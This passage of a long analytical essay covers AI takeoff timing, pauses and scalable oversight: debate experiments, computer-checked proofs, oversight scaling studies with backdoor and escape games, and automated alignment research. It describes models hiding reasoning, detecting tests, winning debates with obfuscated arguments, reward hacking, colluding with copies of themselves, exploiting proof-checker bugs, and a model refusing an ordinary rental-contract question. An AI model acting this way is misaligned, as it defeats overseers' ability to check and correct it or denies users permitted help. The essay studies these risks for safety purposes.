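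In the model, the effect of speeding up AI depends on how people do it. Better software before takeoff leaves AI researchers less to discover during takeoff, whereas more spending on hardware leaves them more to discover and makes it possible to run more of them. Pausing software research while chip buying continues has much the same effect as extra hardware spending.

### How much is a month during takeoff worth?

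Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that safety research will go fastest just after AGI exists. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom assumes that safety research will advance very rapidly for some weeks or months, fairly fast for about a year, at roughly its pre-AGI pace for several years, and very slowly after that. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

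Bostrom assumes the burst of progress in his model, so the model can't be evidence for it. He also counts only the interests of people alive today, which favors launching sooner because many of them will die while they wait. The paper's simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. On those numbers, launching at once raises life expectancy even if the chance of killing everyone is 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is 42. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer wait for a safer launch.

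Some preparation has to start before takeoff, however useful the systems are by then. It takes years to train researchers, pass laws, and do research in which each result builds on the last.

Suppose a month during takeoff is worth *w* months of preparation. Bringing arrival forward by *b* months to lengthen takeoff by *d* months is worthwhile if *w* × *d* exceeds *b*. For example, giving up a year of preparation for six extra months of takeoff breaks even when *w* is 2. But if hurrying leaves the length of takeoff unchanged, *d* is zero and no value of *w* can justify hurrying. If hurrying shortens takeoff, a higher *w* makes hurrying worse. So the belief that time during takeoff is especially valuable supports an early arrival only for people who also accept the overhang argument, and gives everyone else a reason to slow down once takeoff has begun.

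### What do more years before arrival buy, and what do they cost?

McAleese weighs the benefits of delay against the other dangers people face in the meantime. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. The other dangers are of two kinds. State risks, such as nuclear war and asteroid strikes, build up for as long as the world stays vulnerable to them. Step risks come with a particular event, such as the invention of a dangerous technology.

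Using estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, McAleese puts state risk at 0.003 percentage points a year, about 1/300 of the gain from a year of research. If state risk were the only downside of delay, waiting centuries would be worthwhile. But step risks from technologies other than AI, mainly engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers, are much larger, at about 8% this century. McAleese compares this with Ord's figure of 10% for AI and concludes that delay could raise or lower the total risk.

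Comparing the risks per year favours delay more clearly. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is about 0.08 percentage points a year, so waiting would still reduce the total risk even if McAleese's guess about alignment research were ten times too high. But the risk may not be spread evenly. AI that can help design a pathogen may arrive well before any superintelligence that could protect people from it, and the years in between could be unusually dangerous. If the other risks reached one percentage point a year in that period, waiting would not reduce the total risk.

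Forethought compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. The later dates would allow eight or eighteen more years of progress in science and philosophy, and would give governments more time to get used to AI and safety work more time to grow. The effective altruism community, which supports much of that work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would make it two to six times as large. Forethought therefore expects the risk of an AI takeover to be lower if AI arrives later.

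Forethought, however, thinks a long delay would make China more likely to lead, and the authors expect an authoritarian lead to concentrate power. Current methods of building AI may also be unusually safe, because models learn about human values from human writing, and later methods might lack that advantage. The two authors estimated how good the future would be for different AI arrival dates, assuming no AI takeover. Both rated 2035 highest, 30% to 50% better than 2027 and 55% to 90% better than 2045. But they say they could easily have ranked 2027 first on another day.

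The note is mainly about leverage, or how much good a person's work can do if AI arrives at a given date. Forethought thinks people who can start work on takeover risk immediately have the most leverage if AI arrives soon, partly because there is more risk to reduce and fewer others are working on it. Funders have more leverage if it arrives around 2035, when there will be more good projects to pay for. High leverage does not make an early arrival desirable, since it comes partly from the greater risk.

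### Does a pause lengthen the correction window?

A pause before any system has revealed serious flaws adds preparation time, but it cannot lengthen the correction window, which has not yet opened. A pause during the window can lengthen it, depending on how fast developers progress afterward. Suppose the window would have lasted a year, and developers stop for six months halfway through. If they then continue at the old pace, the window lasts eighteen months. If they immediately catch up to where they would have been without the pause, the window still lasts only a year, and half of the progress happens all at once.

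AI Impacts treats the question of catching up as a crux. The forum post *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* reports a possible precedent in the US navy between the world wars, perhaps another in Italy's, and none in the navies of the other great powers. This is weak evidence about AI, because a navy has to build ships before it can catch up, whereas an AI company could start a larger training run on chips it already owns.

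The result also depends on what the pause stops. The effects in the table are rough expectations that follow from the arguments above.

| What stops | What continues | Likely effect on later progress |
|---|---|---|
| The largest training runs | Chip buying and software research | A fast jump when the limit ends |
| Software research | Chip buying | A faster takeoff, with more software gains left to make |
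| New data centres | Software research on existing computers | Slower growth, and a limited jump at first |
| Most computing for AI research, during takeoff | Research on the remainder | A much slower takeoff while the cut lasts |

The forum post *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute* estimates that a company whose computing power for research is cut to a tenth during takeoff would take about six times as long to get from one level of capability to another (80% interval: 3.5 to 8 times) as a company whose computing power stays constant. The slowdown would be greater compared with a company that keeps buying chips. On this estimate, a one-year takeoff would take about six years, which would give a much longer correction window, provided that the cut stays in force and applies to every leading developer.

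A ban on new data centres would do less. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues that existing centres would keep running, while investors would move their money into research and into power supplies for use once the ban ended. The extra software research could bring AGI closer, but it would also leave fewer software gains to be made during takeoff. Hardware would also take time to catch up after the ban. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that the largest data centres usually take several years to build, and gives four to five years for one of Meta's.

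Bostrom lists other ways for a pause to go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Work may also move to secret programmes or less careful countries. For now, companies can choose to stop, and Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that people there still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". A pause during takeoff would require people to keep that power while AI does most of the research.

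### What has the build-out since 2023 changed?

Altman's hope that an early arrival would make coordination easier has held up only partly. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counted five companies that had been able to spend the billions of dollars needed to develop a leading model, and put Chinese developers about eight months behind. An agreement would therefore need few parties. But the same essay describes everyone in the industry as feeling they are in a race, and critics of Altman's argument blame the release of ChatGPT for speeding up that race.

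The effect on the overhang is mixed as well. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expected America's biggest technology companies to spend some $670 billion this year. Second Thoughts reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022 and doubles every seven months. Demand has grown even faster, and the rental price of four-year-old chips has risen sharply, so little hardware now stands idle, which is what Altman's argument requires.

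However, chips already in use can still contribute to a sudden jump in AI capabilities. A company that developed a superhuman AI researcher could switch chips from serving customers to running copies of the researcher, and it would have far more chips than in 2023. Critics of Altman's argument similarly complained that his efforts to raise money for chip manufacturing would add to the hardware at issue in the overhang argument.

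Spending is also still climbing steeply, and it could rise much further after an arrival in 2027. Second Thoughts expects growth in computing power to slow by about 2030, once AI uses most of the world's advanced chip production. By the early 2030s, more chips would be installed, but it would be harder to add to them quickly. In this respect, waiting a few years could make takeoff slower, the opposite of what Altman's argument predicts. The faster AI research that METR measured at Anthropic is also evidence against a slow takeoff after an early arrival.

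## How well can people check what AI systems produce?

A long correction window helps only if people find the flaws before it closes. Some researchers are hopeful that people will, because checking work often takes far less effort than producing it. If that is true of most AI work, people could give AI systems research they could never do themselves, including alignment research, and keep only what passes their checks.

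### When is checking easier than producing?

*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives factoring as an example. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers, nobody else can in practice work out which primes they were, but anyone can confirm a correct answer in a split second. The gap between doing the work and checking it is smaller for sorting. Putting a million names in order takes roughly 20 million comparisons, while confirming that they are in order takes 999,999. But a checker who looked only at the order would also accept a list with half the names missing. Checking is easy only once someone has specified exactly what counts as a good result, as a thorough set of tests does for a program.

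NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. But because NP includes only problems that are easy to check, it isn't evidence of how common such problems are. The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives an example from outside NP where checking is harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

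Paul Christiano replied, in an online exchange with Wentworth, that a customer doesn't need to check every possible program, because they can send back one that is too tangled to judge and ask for a clearer one. Wentworth answered that this works badly against a producer who is trying to fool the checker. He argued that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty. Christiano responded that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either, and that a fair chance of catching bad work is enough to make delegation useful.

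In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces most of the disagreement with Christiano about AI to how well people can check what AI systems produce. Wentworth expects that anyone who closely studied almost any household object, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, would find flaws that make the owner's life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. A desk chair can seem fine in the shop and still cause a sore neck after long hours of work.

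Other work is hard to check because the customer's goal is unclear. Even a mathematical proof that one refrigerator best serves a shopper's long-term values would be useless if the shopper couldn't tell whether the proof described those values correctly. Even the final result may not show whether a piece of work was good. If a hundred people each build one part of a product and it fails, any one of them may never learn whether their part was at fault. Some results also take decades to arrive, as with a pension plan or a dam. Research on aligning superintelligence has the same difficulty, because nobody can run the real test until a superintelligence exists.

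Critics object that Wentworth is attacking a stronger claim than Christiano's, because checking can be easier than producing and still be hard. People who couldn't make a water bottle can still tell whether one leaks, and they are better off buying an imperfect bottle than trying to make their own. Wentworth replies that people can't easily check every property that matters. With AI, the properties that are hard to check may include some that people need to survive.

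Christiano's best argument is that confirming a flaw someone else has found is easier than finding it. It is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. The alignment researcher Jan Leike similarly argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding bugs, but can much more easily decide whether a possible bug is real once a second AI model points to it.

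Wentworth doubts that people can always recognise a flaw after someone points it out, and cites the unreliability of juries, which hear lawyers from both sides. Such failures would mostly go unnoticed, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano answers that in some fields a demonstration can settle the question, since anyone who claims that a program is insecure can prove it by breaking in. That is convincing for software, but it helps less with alignment research, where nobody can safely demonstrate that a method fails on a superintelligence. Even after people fix every bug they have confirmed, they don't know whether others remain.

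### What did people have to check in the Riemann proof?

The most favourable case so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge released no paper for human readers because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the code once, at one line per second for eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

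The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. They worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

| Question about a computer-checked proof | Answer for the Riemann proof |
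|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | It is Mathlib's own statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools confirmed that it does |
| Is the proof valid? | Several independent checkers accepted it, including two that come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof |

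Computers can answer the last three questions, but the first needs human judgement. Buzzard illustrates this with a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof, but it still accepts the statement as meaningful. A mistake that made a statement too weak could be worse, because the computer might accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

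Such mismatches are common. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems in October 2026, and Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI had not said that it did. For one paper, on an algebra conjecture open since 1960, the code proves only a lesser result from the same paper. Some statements are also very long. The company Axiom's computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

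The software that checks proofs can have bugs too. Lean relies on a small core program called the kernel, and a bug in it could let a false proof through. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike in kernel bugs this year as AI models became good at finding them, and a worry that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. When the Riemann proof appeared, Breitner had just built one of the two checkers that come with proofs of their own reliability.

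For the Riemann proof, people could replace an impossible reading task with a short one. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts twenty-odd lines that state what the release proves, including some related results. Mathematicians can trust these results without understanding why they are true. But this method needs a precise statement of the goal, and nobody has written a formal definition of "this AI system pursues what its developers intend" that a computer could check.

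### How does debate help a weaker judge?

Most work has no formal statement to check against, so developers hope that AI can help people judge it. One method of scalable oversight is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018.

1. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, receives a question that the judge can't reliably answer alone.
2. Two copies of a stronger model each defend a different answer.
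3. In each round, both debaters respond to what the other has argued and try to expose its mistakes.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the answer that seems right.
5. If developers are using debate for training, they reward the winner, so the model learns to make arguments that survive attack.

Debate relies on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. Suppose the wrong answer depends on a 200-line calculation with an error in line 140. The judge might never find the error alone, but the honest debater can point to it, and the judge then has to check only that line.

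That hope can fail. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, Irving described earlier experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Some dishonest debaters won with long, complicated arguments that contained an error neither side could find. The honest debater could say only that something was probably wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Irving calls such arguments "obfuscated" and says they could defeat other forms of scalable oversight too. He knows of no good solution.

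### What have recent debate experiments found?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with 507 non-experts on ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Some participants chose between two specific statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, which was the wrong one in half of the runs. The researchers also used AI models as judges.

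| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate helped people answer more accurately, while a single adviser did not. But the people who read debates started below 50%, the score expected from tossing a coin, which left them more room to improve, and they still ended up wrong about two times in five. Their confidence was somewhat informative. Three quarters of the judgements they made with at least 85% confidence were right, but they were that confident in only about 28% of their judgements.

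Among the AI judges, Gemma, a small model, did much worse after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 did only slightly worse, by a margin that could be due to chance. The performance of AI judges matters because people can't read every debate a large training run would produce, so developers would need AI to judge most of them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles with known answers. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution, another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over hearing from the proposer alone. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and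 wrong answers, and most of the gain came from judges endorsing fewer wrong ones. In the other two pairings, debate made no difference.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. Where debate failed, judges tended to treat the objection as one more opinion. This explanation is a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairings. Elasky and colleagues also found that later rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so a single independent critique achieved nearly all of the gain with less computation.

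If the critic has to be better than the judge, people also need to know that the critic is honest. The critics in this experiment could choose their own position and had no evident reason to mislead. A misaligned critic might approve bad work from another copy of itself.

Debate may also improve the models that take part. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares debate with ordinary training on feedback from an AI judge. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Carro and colleagues describe the paper as the first evidence that training through debate makes reward hacking less common. But they also cite an experiment in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

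### What happens as the gap in ability grows?

These experiments use judges that are only somewhat weaker than the debaters, while a superintelligence could be far more capable than any human judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the size of this gap affects oversight. They had many models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 9% of the time.

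Each model had one rating for general ability and separate ratings for its skill in each role. A large gap in general ability may produce only a small gap in skill at a particular game. The table gives estimated success rates for overseeing a system 400 points higher in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which side is correct | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
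| Backdoor code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The estimates take into account nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If five independent checks each succeed 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time. At the same 400-point gap, the success rates fall further when the system being checked is stronger.

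Debate did best, though a judge who guessed between the two sides would be right half the time. The more encouraging result is that more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. In the backdoor game, extra capability helped the attacker more than the inspector, mainly because more capable models wrote working backdoors more often. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

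The percentages are poor forecasts because the models are now old and a simulated escape in a wargame is very different from a real one. But the study suggests that two overseers facing the same gap in ability can have very different chances of success, depending on whether ability helps more with finding faults or with hiding them.

### Can people check a system's aims?

Developers can learn little about a system's aims from checking that its work is correct, so they also test it in situations where a misaligned system might lie, cheat or resist correction. Bad behaviour in these tests reveals a real problem, but a system that behaves well in them may behave differently elsewhere, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

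Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which people or other AI models can read. A plan to cheat in that reasoning is strong evidence of a problem, and it may explain behaviour that would otherwise look like an honest mistake. Reasoning that looks innocent is weaker evidence, because a model may leave out things that influenced its answer. Developers who punish suspicious reasoning may teach a model to hide it.

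According to Irving, the leading AI companies plan to combine scalable oversight with close monitoring and with training meant to give models good character. Each method can make up for some failures of the others. For example, a model with good character would be a more trustworthy critic in a debate, and monitoring might catch a model whose character training had failed. Irving thinks the combination could work but sees no strong argument that it will.

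### Does evidence from today's models carry over?

Irving has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and now holds the same post at Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. According to Tom Reed's summary of the interview, Irving's main worry is that all the evidence about alignment comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. People can mostly tell whether such models have done well, so they can reward good work and correct bad work. Irving expects a "phase shift" once models surpass their supervisors, when the rewards may start to favour work that only looks good.

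Irving gives an example from the board game Go. A program that trains for long enough against one weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent, but it also picks up bad habits that make it lose badly to a strong player. A superhuman model that learns from human approval could similarly become very good at winning approval but worse at the work itself.

Another example is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. It had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions, but after developers also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving thinks more capable models probably do apply what they learn more sensibly to some extent, but that people shouldn't rely on this. Claude Fable, a far more recent model, refused to help him with an ordinary question about a rental contract because it mistook the request for something like a cyberattack.

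Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more optimistic than Irving when the two worked together at OpenAI. Irving recalls that Amodei expected a model trained on enough good behaviour to keep behaving well as it became more capable. The evidence since then fits both views, because neither predicts a breakdown while supervisors can still judge the work.

Since the interview, AI has gone beyond human mathematicians on some famous problems, so it is no longer "below human level" in every field. This does little to weaken Irving's argument, because computers can check proofs mechanically. Better evidence would come from a field where AI surpasses the experts and people still have to judge its work, but experts in that field could not easily tell whether their judgements were right.

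The main reply to Irving is that people supervising a superhuman model will have AI to help them, so they will be more capable overseers than people are today. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes an "oversight gap" between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow this gap by giving people better tools, or widen it by creating more work that needs checking. Better tools also don't guarantee better oversight, since a company may decide they cost too much to use.

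The experiments partly support this reply. Critics helped some judges catch errors they would have missed, and more capable models were better judges in the debate games of Engels and colleagues. But overseers' tools for finding faults have to improve faster than the systems' ability to hide them, and the backdoor game shows that this isn't guaranteed.

Resolution proposes to study superhuman systems before they exist, by building simplified mathematical models of them and proving which oversight methods work in those models. Irving says nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight works. AI may speed up the search for such proofs, since computers can check them. People would then have to judge whether a proof's assumptions describe a real superintelligence, as with the Riemann proof but with far less information.

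## Does work that is hard to check slow AI down, or leave safety behind?

AI companies improve their models fastest on tasks that a computer can score. If AI stays weak at fuzzy tasks, which a computer can't score, people will have to keep doing the fuzzy parts of AI research, and that would delay full automation. But alignment research also contains many fuzzy tasks, so this weakness would leave safety researchers without AI help where they need it most.

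Which effect matters more depends on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to hard-to-check ones, and on whether capability research, the work of making AI more capable, consists mostly of checkable tasks.

Fuzzy tasks also differ in how well people can judge the results. Anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, though it is hard to write down a rule for it. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give the example of most 19th-century physicists, who believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether until decisive experiments and a new theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research has many tasks where human judgement goes wrong like this.

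### What does each combination of answers imply?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the answers matter. Suppose AI does checkable research 100 times as fast as people do, and half of safety research is fuzzy. If skill carries over, AI does fuzzy work ten times as fast as people, but otherwise fuzzy work continues at human speed. If skill doesn't carry over and only 5% of capability research is fuzzy, a year's worth of capability research takes 0.95 ÷ 100 + 0.05 = 0.0595 years, or about three weeks.

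| Does skill carry over? | Fuzzy share of capability research | Time for ten years' worth of capability research | Safety research done in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5% | 1.7 months | 2.6 years' worth |
| Yes | 50% | 6.6 months | 10 years' worth |
| No | 5% | 7 months | 1.2 years' worth |
| No | 50% | 5 years | 10 years' worth |

If AI's skill at checkable work carries over to work that is hard to check, the outcome depends on how much of capability research is checkable. If most of it is, very capable AI arrives soonest and takeoff is fastest. Safety researchers get a great deal of help from AI but still fall behind, and governments have almost no time to react. If half of capability research is hard to check, safety research keeps up. Takeoff is still fast, and very capable AI is delayed only by the time AI needs to learn the hard-to-check work.

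If AI's skill at easily checked work does not carry over to work that is hard to check, and half of capability research is hard to check, AI only doubles the pace of both capability and safety research. Very capable AI arrives late, takeoff is slow, and people keep making the important research decisions. People who find AI's poor judgement reassuring probably have this future in mind.

The same poor judgement is most dangerous when capability research is mostly checkable, because that research then goes 17 times as fast as today while safety research goes only twice as fast. The company still needs its staff for the 5% of capability research that is hard to check, so it doesn't yet have a superhuman AI researcher. A forecaster who waits for that usual milestone could miss seven months in which capability research advances as much as it would in a decade at today's pace.

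Progress is even faster when skill carries over, so someone who mainly wants time to pass laws might fear carry-over more. Without carry-over, though, safety researchers lack help in judging whether a system is safe to use. A company could move people from capability research to safety, but its safety staff would have to grow more than eightfold to keep up.

### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over to fuzzy ones?

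In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but point out that most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use tasks where success is easy to verify. Their CRUX project therefore tests AI agents on open-ended research.

CRUX's first results appear in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which introduces a method called shadow evaluation. The researchers gave leading AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. One recurring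 fault was that the agents misjudged how good research must be to merit publication.

Earlier agents had more trouble with the engineering. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce machine-learning papers with six AI agents, each responsible for a stage of the work. Three attempts failed while the agents were running or evaluating their experiments. The agents fell back on habits from their training data, strayed from their plans when these became difficult to carry out, and lost track of earlier work. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted at an experimental conference for AI authors.

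These studies used different agents and different questions, so they give only a rough idea of the trend. They are consistent with engineering improving faster than judgement. But two shadow evaluations are a small sample, and a single round of tests can show a gap but not whether it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

Geoffrey Irving thinks people overrate this bottleneck. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that softer skills such as intuition and fuzzy planning lag behind checkable ones, but probably not by years. He doesn't expect a sudden leap in ability. Companies can use AI models to judge work that has no automatic score, and customer use shows them which tasks their models handle badly. They then buy or generate training data for those tasks, gradually extending training to work that is harder to check. Irving expects superintelligence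 within two or three years, though Reed notes that he also allows for ten to twenty.

Models have improved at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can judge writing fairly well, so human feedback is a good guide for training. Where human judgement is systematically wrong, the same method trains a model to repeat or exploit the errors. Irving is a co-author of their paper, and the two views are compatible. AI could soon become good at the fuzzy work that people can judge, including much of what capability research needs, and remain unreliable at work they can't judge.

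AI judges may not be much help with the remaining tasks. *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?* compares an AI reviewer's scores for research papers with those of human reviewers. On average, human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.52 points higher than rejected ones (6.54 versus 5.02), while the AI reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher (5.59 versus 5.34). Human scores should match the decisions better, since conferences use them to decide which papers to accept. Even so, a model trained on the AI reviewer's scores would get only a weak signal of what experts consider good.

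Carry-over is also hard to measure, because testing whether a model has become good at a task requires some way to grade it. Shadow evaluations solve this by using judges who have already done the research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar test with research finished after a model's training data ends, and another in which non-experts use AI help to judge work that experts can grade. These methods don't work for questions that no expert can answer yet, which are common in alignment research.

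### Is capability research mostly checkable?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a measurement improved. In "normal science", they check whether an experiment was sound and a hypothesis fits the data, or whether the mathematics is right. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they mostly have to rely on thinking, and people have a poor record of reaching agreement that way. Carlsmith classes a lot of capability research as number-go-up and some as normal science. He classes much alignment research as normal science, but an important part as conceptual.

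Capability researchers can train a model, test it on a benchmark, change the training and try again. Alignment researchers can't safely run the real test, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how well the results apply to the system they care about. Alignment mistakes are also more serious. Reed paraphrases Irving as saying that developers notice when a capability experiment produces a weak model and can try again, but a serious alignment failure may be irreversible.

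Some evidence suggests that capability research needs judgement too. OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' judgement, and the agents in the shadow evaluations failed to answer ordinary AI research questions. But a company can profit from a method that raises its models' scores even if no expert would accept a paper about it. METR found faster progress at Anthropic, which also suggests that weak judgement doesn't prevent a substantial speed-up, at least on well-specified tasks.

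Judgement also matters less when mistakes waste little time or money. A team that can run only three experiments has to choose them well, while one that can run hundreds may do better by trying many ideas. Wen, Qiu and colleagues make this point about "research taste" in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, after an experiment in which agents improved their methods by repeated trials. This applies less to the largest training runs, because even a rich company can't afford hundreds of them. Capability research therefore probably needs more judgement than the 5% in the table, but I see no good evidence that it needs as much as alignment research.

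Companies want to sell AI that can do fuzzy work, so they have a reason to get better at evaluating it. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, since tools built for other fields could help alignment researchers. But he warns that in an intelligence explosion, the tools might arrive after most of the time for alignment research has gone.

### Could thousands of AI researchers solve alignment?

Many people who are optimistic about alignment expect AI to do most of the work. The forum post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, imagines 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers working at ten times human speed. They would do 100,000 researcher-years of work in a calendar year. According to the post, they would do far more within months than the whole field has done so far.

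This total overstates the gain if each discovery depends on the one before, because no single line of work could make more than ten years of progress in that time. The post's author accepts that this might matter and suggests that a short pause could give the AI researchers more time.

Carlsmith's version of the plan aims for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term based on Leike's work. This is AI that safely does every mental task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and it would greatly speed up the remaining work. Carlsmith would start by automating the research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs. These AIs would then test and improve oversight methods, study how models behave on unfamiliar tasks, and look for signs of deception. People could use the results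 to automate conceptual research more safely.

The forum post adds that no system would have to align one vastly smarter than itself. Developers would start with AI they could trust with research tasks that take an expert a year. They would ask it to build a slightly more capable system that they could trust with two-year tasks, and so on. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody could trust such an AI until alignment was solved.

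### Can people tell good alignment research from plausible alignment research?

A commenter on the post asked how people would know whether an AI doing research had made its successor more obedient or just better at evading oversight. Another recalled an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball, because the human graders couldn't tell the difference. An AI doing research could likewise learn to produce alignment plans that fool people.

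Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen even if no AI system is secretly working against people. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. AI agents doing research may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent testing a model for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

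Several sound studies can together support the wrong conclusion. Suppose a scheming system has a 50% chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, it has about a 0.1% chance of passing them all. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and a scheming system would pass every test if that assumption were false. If there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, the system's chance of passing all ten rises to about 10%. People might not notice the shared assumption, especially if copies of one model designed all the tests.

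The post's author replies that people won't need to check the later research themselves. If superintelligent systems build vast structures in space, slightly weaker systems will supervise them, and the outcome depends on whether those supervisors are aligned. As AI does more work that people can't evaluate, it can also put more work into evaluation. People need to align only the first system in the chain, which need not be much smarter than they are.

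This reply makes the task smaller, but everything then depends on the first system. People would have to trust it with year-long research projects, and the shadow evaluations show that judging even six days of open-ended work takes a lot of expertise. Carlsmith's plan has an advantage because it starts with research that experiments can test. But people would still have to decide whether an experiment is evidence about a much more capable system.

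### What have experiments in automated alignment research found?

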